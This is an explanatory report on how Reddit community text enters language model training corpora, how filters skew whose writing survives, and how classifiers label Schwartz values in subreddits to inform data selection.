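# Whose values language models learn from online community text, and whether value labels can guide the choice of training data

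## How community text reaches a language model, and what a value label is

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers train it on a corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. Some of that text comes from posts and comments in online communities, on sites such as Reddit, which has thousands of topic forums called subreddits. The people who write there are not a representative sample of any wider population, because they chose the forum themselves, and they write about what drew them to it. A model that learns from their text may pick up some of their views about what matters in life, along with their facts and phrasing.

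Psychologists call such views values and usually measure them with questionnaires, but software can now try to identify them from text alone. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) to recognise ten values in millions of Reddit posts and comments. They suggested that developers should use this kind of information when deciding which communities' text to train on. Judging that suggestion requires knowing how a post gets into a corpus, what a model learns from it, and what it means for a text to have a value.

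### From a forum post to a corpus

Take an invented post in r/HOA, a subreddit about homeowners' associations, the American residents' bodies that set rules for a neighbourhood:

> The HOA fined my neighbour for painting his front door blue. Good. Nobody forced him to buy here.

Other members vote a post up or down, which affects how many people see it and can also determine whether a collector keeps it. Borenstein and colleagues, who gathered Reddit text for analysis, not training, dropped every post and comment with fewer than ten words or fewer than ten upvotes. They also left out subreddits with fewer than 5,000 subscribers. A collector who uses rules like these keeps the writing a community liked and drops unpopular replies from the same threads.

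Next, model developers need a way to get the text from the site. A crawler can copy the public page, which is how the Common Crawl archive gathers much of the web. A third party can download posts through the site's programming interface (API). The site can also sell a licence. Reddit's deals with OpenAI and Google are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

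Reddit is closing the free routes to its text. It plans to end its RSS feeds, which let other software read new posts automatically, on 13 November 2026, and blames AI scraping (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*). It has also announced that its remaining public API access will end in March 2027 (notice quoted in Heer, 2026, *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*). Existing agreements will stay in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements*). Reddit is also suing SerpApi, which it accuses of scraping its content for sale to the AI firm Perplexity, and a federal judge in Manhattan has let most of the case go ahead (Law360, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). New Reddit text will probably go increasingly to companies that pay for it, making it harder for outside researchers to check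 which communities a corpus holds.

Most of what a crawler collects never reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, starting with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters (rules or classifiers that decide which documents stay) removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The post about the blue door is very short, but a crawler saves whole pages, so the post would be kept or removed with the rest of its thread.

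One classifier then sorted the surviving documents into 24 topics, and another scored their quality. The quality classifier learned from good examples, which included several sets of chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five", and from bad examples, which were a sample of ordinary web text. One Reddit community's style of patient explanation therefore helped define quality for the rest of the web, and a post about a personal quarrel probably scores lower.

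The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how much of each source to train on. The proportions can differ a lot from those of the text they collected. The Olmo team used 4.51 trillion of its 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages (a token is a word or a piece of one), but repeated some of its 137 billion tokens of computer code to reach 409 billion. To choose the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, measured each on a set of test tasks, fitted a formula that predicts task results from the mix, and took the mix with the best predicted average. The final mix was 76.1% web pages and 13.6% academic documents. The team chose data by topic, quality and task performance, so values could enter only as a side effect.

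The share of community text in a training corpus is often hard to determine. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) gives a breakdown of Dolma 1.6, an older open corpus that listed Reddit as a separate source. Reddit supplied 2.9% of its tokens and Common Crawl supplied 74.6%. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has no separate Reddit source. A forum thread can enter that mix only as one of about three billion web pages, and a developer who wanted to select text by community would first have to sort those pages by web address.

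### What a model learns from it

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable, and repeats this over the whole corpus. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) points out that nobody has to label anything, because the text already shows which word follows the ones before it.

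A toy case shows what this does with opinions. Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages that begin "They fined him for the blue door, which is", and that 68 of them go on with "ridiculous" and 32 with "fair". Let *p* be the probability the model gives to "ridiculous", and 1 − *p* the probability it gives to "fair". The usual penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the word that came next, so the average penalty is

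−0.68 log *p* − 0.32 log(1 − *p*).

This is lowest at *p* = 0.68, so the best prediction matches the proportions in the corpus. A model that put all its probability on the majority's answer would incur a very large loss on the other 32 passages.

Now suppose that 80 of the passages come from a home-improvement forum, where the word is "fair" in 20% of passages, and 20 come from r/HOA, where it is "fair" in 80%. Each forum then contributes 16 of the 32 uses of "fair". If the preceding text shows which forum a passage comes from, the best prediction for "fair" is 20% for the home-improvement forum and 80% for r/HOA, so the model has to learn both communities' opinions to predict well. If the preceding text doesn't show the forum, the best prediction is the blend, 32%. If r/HOA's share doubles to 40 passages in 100, the blend rises to 44%, even though opinions in both forums are unchanged.

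Saying that a model has absorbed a community's values can mean two things. It can mean that the model is able to voice them, for example by writing as a committed HOA board member in a way that a real board member would recognise. It can also mean that the model has them as default values, the ones its answers favour when the user hasn't asked for a particular viewpoint. A model can voice many outlooks and still have narrow defaults. The way a developer draws words from the model also affects which values its answers favour. A program that always prints the most likely word would answer "ridiculous" every time, turning a 68% majority in the corpus into 100% of the answers.

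A developer can try to shift a model's defaults by changing a community's share of the training data. Removing the community could also weaken the model's ability to express that community's views. For example, a developer who cut r/HOA to make a model favor rules less might get one that explains poorly why people like them.

Unlike the perfect predictor in the toy case, real models generalise across similar contexts, so their defaults need not be proportional to corpus shares. Post-training, the later stages that turn the pretrained base model into an assistant, can change the defaults again. Experiments are needed to find out how closely real models follow the toy case's arithmetic.

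### Schwartz's ten values

Most work on labelling a community's values takes its vocabulary from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide the life of a person or group. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) traces the original theory to a 56-item questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries filled in, which yielded ten values. A refined version, based on 6,059 participants in ten countries, divides the same range of values into 19.

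| Value | What it covers | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back from acts that upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
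| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
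| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

The order of the rows matters because the theory arranges the values in a circle, with the last row next to the first. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so someone who prizes tradition will tend to prize conformity too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as conservation does with openness to change. The theory treats the circle as a continuum without sharp boundaries, so if one reader labels a post "tradition", a second reader who labels it "conformity" makes a much smaller error than one who labels it "stimulation".

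Schwartz wanted a set of values that people in every society would recognise, so that researchers could compare cultures. Borenstein and colleagues note that the framework suits populations better than individuals, and they take this as a reason to apply it to whole forums. That seems fair, but a forum differs in kind from a national sample. The theory is also about priorities. Nearly everyone cares somewhat about both security and self-direction, but people differ in how they rank them. A questionnaire measures this ranking by asking each person about all ten values, whereas a forum post usually touches on one or two and gives no information about how the writer ranks the rest.

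### Expressed, held and endorsed values

The post about the blue door appears to favour conformity, which is its expressed value. The writer's held value is what he or she cares about, and it may be different. Perhaps the writer worries about the resale price of the house, can't stand the neighbour, or is making fun of people who talk like this. The endorsed value is what the community approves of. If the post collects 400 upvotes, r/HOA seems to endorse conformity, though some people may have upvoted the post because they read it as a joke.

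In pretraining, a model is trained only on the text, not on the writer's motives, and votes affect it only through which text the collectors kept. Expressed values are therefore the natural thing to measure if the concern is what a model will learn to say, but held values matter more if the model is meant to represent the people in a community. The text is indirect evidence of those held values.

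Even the value a post expresses depends somewhat on the reader. Epstein and colleagues define value expression as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a value. Their example is a post saying that not all disabilities are visible. All their readers agreed that the post strongly expresses concern for others in general and does not express tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a stranger's appearance, while others saw little humility in it. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid.

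A value label is a judgement, by a reader or a classifier, that a text expresses a given value. It can include both relevance, which is whether the text bears on the value, and stance, which is whether it supports or opposes the value. Relevance alone can mislead because people who reject a value may still talk about it often. In the Borenstein results, for example, r/atheism is among the subreddits with the highest relevance for tradition.

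### Classifiers and the numbers that describe them

A text classifier gives a text a score for each category, typically a probability. Whoever uses it sets a threshold, often 0.5, above which the label applies. The classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled, called training data, and its developers should test it on examples not used in training. A good test result holds only for text similar to the test examples. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It could misjudge reviews of electric toothbrushes, because "runs for a long time" is high praise for a toothbrush but doubtful praise for a film.

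Suppose a classifier looks for tradition in 1,000 posts, of which 50 really express it. It flags 60 posts, 40 of them rightly.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag: 40/60, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of deserving posts that got one: 40/50, or 0.80.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. It is low if either one is low.

Accuracy alone would make this classifier look better than it is. It labels 970 of 1,000 posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 950 correctly. Precision also depends on how common the value is. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts expressed tradition, and the classifier kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 8 of its 29 flags would be correct, a precision of 0.28. This matters for forum text because Borenstein and colleagues found that randomly chosen Reddit posts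 are unlikely to express any Schwartz value. A classifier can therefore score much better on a test set rich in values than it would on a whole corpus.

For scores and rankings, researchers report correlation, which runs from −1 (one quantity falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of items. If a classifier and a reader each rank three posts by how strongly they express security, but disagree on the order of the top two, Spearman's correlation is 0.5. A single swap lowers the correlation a lot when there are so few items, so researchers average over many such rankings.

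Labels supplied by people also need checking. Two readers will agree on some posts by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Say two readers agree on 80 posts in 100. If each says "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.6. If each says "yes" to 90 posts, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa falls slightly below zero. Low agreement can come from careless readers or vague instructions. It can also mean that the posts have no single right label, as Epstein and colleagues argue. A classifier trained on majority votes then learns a typical reader's impression and hides the disagreement.

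### The proposal

Borenstein and colleagues make the suggestion about training data in a broader impact statement at the end of their paper. They write that Reddit text is accessible, plentiful and of relatively good quality, and that developers often train on it. They therefore consider recognising the values of the communities behind it "crucial for making informed decisions about incorporating the data". They expect this to help models reflect the diverse perspectives within those communities, and they also mention models better attuned to the needs of particular communities, possibly protected ones.

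They suggest this use but do not test it. Their experiments compare the labels with human judgements, earlier social science and surveys; they train no language model on text chosen by value. They also offer no rule for choosing text, so a developer who learns that r/vegan is hostile to conformity still does not know whether to give that community's text more weight, less, or the same.

At a minimum, the proposal asks developers to know what is in their data before they use it, which is hard to object to. It can also be read as asking them to use the labels to shape a model's values, which requires much more. The labels have to match what the texts express, even in forums quite unlike the classifier's training material. Changing the data mix has to change the model's defaults, and that change has to last through post-training. Someone also has to decide which mix of values is right, which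 a classifier can't do.

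## Corpus audits: whose writing is collected and whose is filtered out

Borenstein and colleagues want developers to know which communities their text comes from. The most direct way to find out is a corpus audit, in which researchers examine a body of training text, or a filter that helped to produce one, and count whose writing is included and whose is missing. The result depends on several rounds of selection. Most people in a forum rarely write, collectors take only some of what the others write, and filters discard most of what is collected.

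### Who writes on Reddit

Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Surveys disagree about how many Americans use the site. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on 5,022 adults, put the share at 26%, up from 18% in 2021. Weeks later, Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put it at 45%. Pew mailed invitations to a random sample of addresses and accepted answers online, on paper and by phone. Verasight, a survey firm, used a panel it had recruited partly through online targeting. Its members probably use more websites than the average person, so Pew's figure is likely to be more accurate.

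About 40% of college graduates in Pew's survey used Reddit, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less. Men, people under 30 and Democrats were also more likely to use it. *Reddit's Power Users Could Be a Great Audience For B2B Brands* (He, 2025), an analysis for the polling firm Morning Consult, found that frequent users are mainly male and millennial, with higher incomes. For the earlier users who wrote Reddit's older text, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites 2016 figures in which 71% of users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 43% to 19%.

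These surveys count users, and most users write very little. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit's comments for 2021 month by month. In an average month, about ten million people commented in roughly 200,000 subreddits. The most active 20% of these commenters wrote 84% of the comments, and about half commented only once. These figures exclude people who only read.

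The imbalance grows with the size of the forum. If *U* people comment in a subreddit in a month, the total number of comments *C* is roughly

*C* = *U* + 0.33 *U*^1.27.

A subreddit with 1,000 commenters would get about 3,100 comments, or 3.1 each. One with 100,000 commenters would get about 840,000, or 8.4 each, and the extra comments come disproportionately from its busiest members. To check whether large forums might be more likely to contain a few compulsive commenters by chance, Machado and colleagues simulated subreddits by assigning commenters at random. The pattern largely disappeared in the simulations. The forums that supply the most text are therefore the ones where a small core of members does most of the writing.

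*Online discussions*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives some idea of who is in that core. It describes a field experiment in which 520 people in the United States discussed 20 political topics over four weeks in six private subreddits. The most active participants tended to be male and very interested in politics. People who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful tended to stay silent, but active users who felt this way commented more. Paying people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment led more of them to take part, but only moderately reduced the dominance of the heaviest commenters. The participants knew that researchers were watching, and politics may attract a different core from knitting or car repair. Still, the experiment suggests that a forum's text can be more combative than its members.

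Votes may correct some of this. Readers who never comment can still upvote, so a collector who keeps only well-liked posts gives them some influence. But they can only choose among what active members wrote.

### Who gets picked up

OpenAI made early use of Reddit's votes to choose training data for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The corpus, WebText, consisted of text from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit's users helped select the text, but other people wrote most of it.

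The original WebText corpus is unavailable, so Gururangan and colleagues examined an open copy, OpenWebText. It covers 311,000 web domains, but 1% of them supply 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian are the largest sources, at 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post and the New York Times. Mainstream news dominates the corpus, which was put together by volunteers who were young and mostly male.

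Reddit users' choices about which pages to share then affected much more of the web. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a quality classifier to tell Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia articles and books from ordinary web text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the classifier for the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, was trained on Reddit-linked pages alone. A page that no Reddit user had seen was more likely to stay in the corpus if it resembled pages that Reddit users had shared. More recently, Olmo 3's quality classifier included Reddit users' own writing, from "Explain Like I'm Five", among its examples of high-quality text.

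Forum text now enters open corpora mainly through general web crawls. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) lists the document sources for 12 open corpora. Common Crawl supplies 78% of the documents in Dolma and 100% in RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline. A corpus built entirely from Common Crawl includes an r/HOA thread if the crawler happened to save the page and the filters kept it, without anyone having to decide whether to include the subreddit. The filtering criteria therefore matter a great deal for community text.

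### What quality filters prefer

The main audits of filters covered writing other than forum posts, so applying their results to forums takes some care. Gururangan and colleagues chose school newspapers because a school's address can be matched to census data. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description, training it on 240 million tokens of "good" text and 240 million of ordinary web text. It told the two apart well, with an F1 of 0.90. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools, where each score is the filter's estimate of the probability that an article belongs with the good text.

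Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated places scored higher. Taken one at a time, the effects were small. A one-point rise in a school's average score went with any of these:

- 14 percentage points more urban population in the county
- 17 percentage points more adults with college degrees in the ZIP code
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students.

The filter tended to favor schools in privileged places. If one hypothetical school's county were 70 percentage points more urban than another's, with 34 percentage points more graduates and home values four times as high, its articles would score about nine points higher on average. But all the characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and public schools scored slightly higher than private ones, so the filter did not sort schools neatly by wealth.

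The topic and style of a student's article mattered more. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. These effects would count against forum posts, which are often short and personal. A crawler saves whole threads, which makes the text longer but doesn't remove the pronouns. Gururangan and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to social media. The exact numbers probably don't, but a filter trained on news, books and Wikipedia would presumably give lower scores to casual conversation too.

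The filter does not appear simply to recognise good writing. It scored news sites with poor records for accuracy no differently from reliable ones. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, it scored non-fiction higher than poetry and plays.

Lucy and colleagues covered a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page and used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location from it. They paired each "about" page with another page from the same site and ran ten filters on those pages. Some filters score quality and others check whether a page is in English. For most filters, the team simulated a strict cut that kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages and a mild cut that removed only the lowest-scoring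 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, the strict cut would keep about 10% of the pages from each occupation and the mild cut would remove about 10%.

| What the filter looks for | Kept most often under the strict cut | Removed most often under the mild cut |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to pages linked on Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27%, realtors 26% |
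| Resemblance to pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30%, historians 30% | Quilters 25%, crafters 24%, home inspectors 24% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia articles | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33%, conductors 32% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20%, "mommas" 20% |
| English text (the fastText classifier) | Christians 32%, Catholics 31%, missionaries 31% | Lighting designers 19%, production designers 18%, cinematographers 16% |

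The filter trained on Reddit-linked pages gives high scores to much the same kinds of pages that one would expect Reddit's users to like. In a regression on topic, region and whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation, many topics affected the scores more than either of the other two variables, especially for the quality classifiers. Whether a writer's work passes the filter therefore depends heavily on its subject. Because subreddits form around subjects, a classifier that scores software above quilting is in effect selecting some communities over others.

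The fastText classifier only identifies a page's language, yet English pages by people who call themselves Christian were three times as likely as average to survive the strict cut. This is probably because religious pages contain a lot of ordinary prose, whereas low scores often went to pages that listed product names and specifications. Developers normally set a much looser threshold, so the real effect is presumably smaller. Not all filters favour religion. The hand-written rules from DeepMind's Gopher model removed only 16% of pages by self-described atheists, compared with 26% of individuals' pages overall. Filters can clearly change how much text by religious people a corpus contains, even when they weren't designed with religion in mind.

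One English detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some low-scoring pages were in two languages, and on others the detectors had misclassified English text full of foreign names as another language. The filters generally favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP. The sample leaves out anyone without a website, which probably includes most people who write only in forums.

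### Dialect and blocked words

Some communities' writing differs in grammar as well as topic from the text that filters are designed to keep. Deas and colleagues searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own rules that many African Americans speak. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. Using a classifier that other researchers had trained on tweets, they identified the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in most of the corpora. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. These shares are tiny, though the right share isn't obvious because speakers often write in mainstream English.

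The real shares may be lower still. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had picked out of C4, an older corpus that comes entirely from Common Crawl. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The share was lowest, at 23%, for texts with a probability above 0.9. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and artists' names. In the filtered version of C4, the annotators thought that 51% of the texts that did have features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts.

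C4's blocklist removes any page containing a banned word. C4 also exists in a version without this filter, and comparing the two versions gives the clearest evidence of what a single filter does. The blocklist cuts the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it cuts the documents that the classifier identified as African American Language from 447,000 to 281,000, a loss of 37%. The classifier's mistakes affect both African American Language counts, so the exact loss is uncertain, but it is much larger than the loss for the whole corpus.

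The broader test is less convincing. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web texts that the classifier had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen filters gave the African American texts lower average scores. But the annotators had rejected most of the C4 texts in that probability range, so the filters may partly have been giving low scores to lists of names. The African American texts were also shorter, averaging about 510 words against 785, and both earlier audits found that length tends to raise scores. Previous research on toxicity filters found a difference in the same direction, which makes the result more believable, but the test doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from the dialect itself.

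### Writing about a group and writing by it

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) also tested the C4 blocklist, along with three other filters, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The blocklist consists of sexual vocabulary and ignores context. It flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

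Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't measure the chance that a filter will delete a sentence about a given group. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the filters together flag 200 about the first and 400 about the second. If the blocklist accounts for 77% of the first group's flags and 49% of the second's, it removes 154 sentences about the first group and 196 about the second, so the group with the higher percentage loses less text. The published figures show that the blocklist is responsible for a larger share of the flags on transgender mentions, but not that those mentions are more likely to be removed overall.

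The other filters did not flag transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones, and Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 20.5% and 23.0%. HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.1% of both. The problem is specific to one crude list, which a developer could replace.

The study also asked two linguistics undergraduates which of 500 sentences they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged, including a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate the share of all deleted text that deserved to stay. The two readers agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. Their judgements are good evidence that the filters make obvious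 mistakes, but only weak evidence of the error rate.

A mention of a group is also weak evidence of who wrote the text. A sentence about a transgender woman may come from her own blog, a newspaper, a hostile forum or a pornographic advert, and a filter based on a list of sexual words probably catches the adverts most often. Removing the adverts might improve how a model depicts transgender people, while removing the blog would lose something a transgender woman wanted to say. The audit counts both as a lost mention. The distinction matters for community text because a forum whose users constantly discuss a group may have no members from that group.

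### Who may still collect

Reddit's new restrictions also affect whose writing is collected, in a way that no filter audit can measure. Once free access to new posts ends, collectors without a licence will depend more on old archives. The archive used in Machado and colleagues' study runs from December 2005 to December 2021, before much of the growth that Pew recorded. An open corpus that relies on such an archive would reflect the interests and politics of Reddit's users in those years, while a licensed one could include current posts.

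Licensing is still a small part of Reddit's business. Advertising brought in $847 million of its $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Everything else, including data licences, brought in $48 million, or about 5%. Reddit therefore has a strong interest in keeping people on the site, where they see adverts. It told shareholders that visits from search engines had fallen by more than a million a week on average in October, and that daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if this continued. People who arrive from a search probably write less than regular members, so the supply of new text may fall more slowly than the audience.

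All four filter audits relied on open corpora, public crawls or published filters. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, and private licences will put more forum text out of auditors' reach.

### Share and influence

Even a complete audit of a corpus may not measure a community's share of what the model learns. If a community wrote 0.1% of the documents, and those documents were a third of the average length, they would hold only about 0.03% of the tokens. If the developer then used that source four times and the rest once, the share would rise to about 0.13%. An audit of the finished mix can correct for both document length and repetition, but most audits examine an earlier stage.

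Influence also depends on what else the corpus contains. If r/HOA supplies nearly all the text about homeowners' associations, its posts could determine what a model says about them even if they are a tiny share of the corpus. The same amount of text about a presidential election would barely matter among millions of news articles. A filter can also remove a community whose opinions match everyone else's without changing the model's answers much. None of the four filter audits trained a language model to measure what difference the removed text would have made.

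These audits counted places, occupations, dialects and names rather than measuring values. Other audits count documents by political leaning. Members of two subreddits may be the same kinds of people and still disagree about tradition or security, and finding that out requires reading what they wrote.

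## Machine labelling of values in Reddit communities

Borenstein and colleagues labelled the values in 11,616 subreddits, using nine million posts and comments that total 558 million words. Reading all of it once at 250 words a minute would take one person about 18 years of full-time work, so they trained two classifiers, one to estimate a text's relevance to each value and the other to estimate its stance towards that value.

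The text dates from January to August 2022. The team excluded items with fewer than ten words or ten upvotes, anything not in English, adult subreddits, and subreddits with fewer than 250 usable items. They took a random 1,000 items from each of the larger subreddits so that the biggest forums wouldn't dominate the data. Half the items have 26 words or fewer, and the classifiers process each one on its own. They would label a reply such as "Good, nobody forced him to buy a house there in the first place" without access to the post about the fine and the blue door.

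### The training examples

The relevance classifier learned from two collections that other researchers had labelled. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built the first, *ValueNet*, from 21,374 descriptions of everyday situations, averaging only 12 tokens each, which they found by searching a larger database for keywords associated with each value. Four crowdworkers read each description alongside the definition of a value and answered "yes" if the situation promoted the value, "no" if it hindered it, or "unrelated". Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.48. Qiu and colleagues kept only the situations on which at least three of the four agreed, so a classifier trained on them gets few examples that readers disagree about.

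The second collection, which later papers call ValueArg, comes from *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022). Of its 5,270 short arguments, 5,020 are American, written by crowdworkers for or against positions on 71 controversial topics. Three annotators per argument, all based in the United States, decided which of 54 detailed values could justify it. For example, the values they chose for the argument that austerity would reduce a country's deficit were having no debts, having a stable society and being responsible. Agreement was again moderate, at 0.49 on a measure similar to kappa.

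In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023), Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues had already combined the two collections by mapping ValueArg's labels onto Schwartz's ten values. They also tested how well a classifier trained on one collection performs on the other, and compared the classifier with a simple list of words associated with each value.

| Method | F1 on ValueNet | F1 on ValueArg |
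|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Classifier trained on ValueNet | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained on ValueArg | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on both | 0.63 | 0.81 |

On unfamiliar text, the trained classifier did worse than the word list in one case and about the same in the other. Borenstein and colleagues' relevance classifier has an F1 of 0.76 on the two collections together, but that score is weak evidence of how well it works on Reddit, where people write in fragments, jokes and replies. The test sets also contain far more value-laden text than an ordinary forum.

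### From posts to a community's score

The relevance classifier takes a post and the name of a value, and returns the probability that the post expresses that value. It does this for each of ten values, so a post can express several or none. If the probability for a value is above 0.5, the stance classifier gives the post a score between −1 (against the value) and +1 (for it). Borenstein and colleagues trained the stance classifier only on the "yes" and "no" answers in ValueNet, because ValueArg doesn't record stance.

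They then average the scores for each subreddit. Relevance is averaged over all its posts and comments, but stance only over those that passed the 0.5 threshold. Here is how this would work for tradition in an invented baking forum with three posts:

| Invented post | Relevance | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| We still bake my great-grandmother's Easter bread every year, exactly her way | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| I've stopped making the family Christmas cake, nobody needs these old rituals | 0.7 | −0.6 |
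| Which brand of flour do you all buy for your sourdough starter? | 0.2 | none |
| Forum average | 0.6 | +0.1 |

The relevance is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6, and the stance is (0.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.1. The subreddit gets a relevance and a stance for each of the ten values, or 20 numbers in total.

Neither of the two people who wrote about tradition was indifferent to it, although the forum's stance of 0.1 suggests indifference. The same can happen on a larger scale. A forum with 50 posts at +0.8 and 50 at −0.8 has an average stance of zero, as does a forum with 100 posts at 0. Training data from the first would contain a lot of argument for and against tradition, while data from the second would contain almost none. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of numbers per subreddit hides differences between posts. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores as well would fix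 this particular problem, since it is 0.8 in the first forum and 0 in the second.

A harder problem is that a negative label may reflect the events a text describes rather than the writer's view of them. ValueNet's workers judged whether a situation promoted or hindered a value, and Borenstein and colleagues' instructions to their own annotators also count a text as negative if it describes a situation where the value is "disregarded or broken". One comment in their data points out that a detailed police report describes a man beating his girlfriend, and the classifier labels the comment negative towards conformity. The man broke a social norm, but the commenter was presumably condemning him for it.

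A forum full of complaints about rule-breakers could therefore be labelled hostile to rules. r/BadNeighbors and r/policebrutality are among the subreddits most relevant to conformity, and their members probably complain because they want people to behave better. A developer who removed such forums to make a model more respectful of social norms might remove a lot of text that defends those norms.

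### How well the labels match readers' judgements

Because so few Reddit posts express any value, Borenstein and colleagues did not test the classifiers on a random sample. To check the relevance classifier, they ran it on 10,000 posts and 10,000 comments and picked sets of three items for each value: one with a score above 0.8, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one below 0.2. Three of the researchers then each ranked the items in 50 sets, five per value, by how strongly they expressed the value. The researchers' rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.63 with one another, and the classifier's ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with their combined ranking.

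The classifier clearly does better than chance, which would give a correlation of about zero. But the test was fairly easy, because the classifier had scored the items in each set far apart. Combining the readers' rankings also evens out some of their individual differences, which probably raises the correlation. And with only 50 sets, the true correlation could easily be 0.15 higher or lower.

The classifier did better at picking the top item in each set, scoring 0.87 out of 1 on a measure called NDCG@1. This measure gives partial credit for a wrong choice, so picking at random would score 0.67 if the readers' first, second and third choices were worth 3, 2 and 1 points.

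A ranking also can't show whether the 0.5 threshold is in the right place, because one item has to come first even if none of the three expresses the value. The classifier gave a score above 0.8 for power to a post that asked people to name their favourite song from an album to perform live. The published results don't include precision or recall on Reddit text, so a developer can't tell what share of the flagged posts were flagged correctly.

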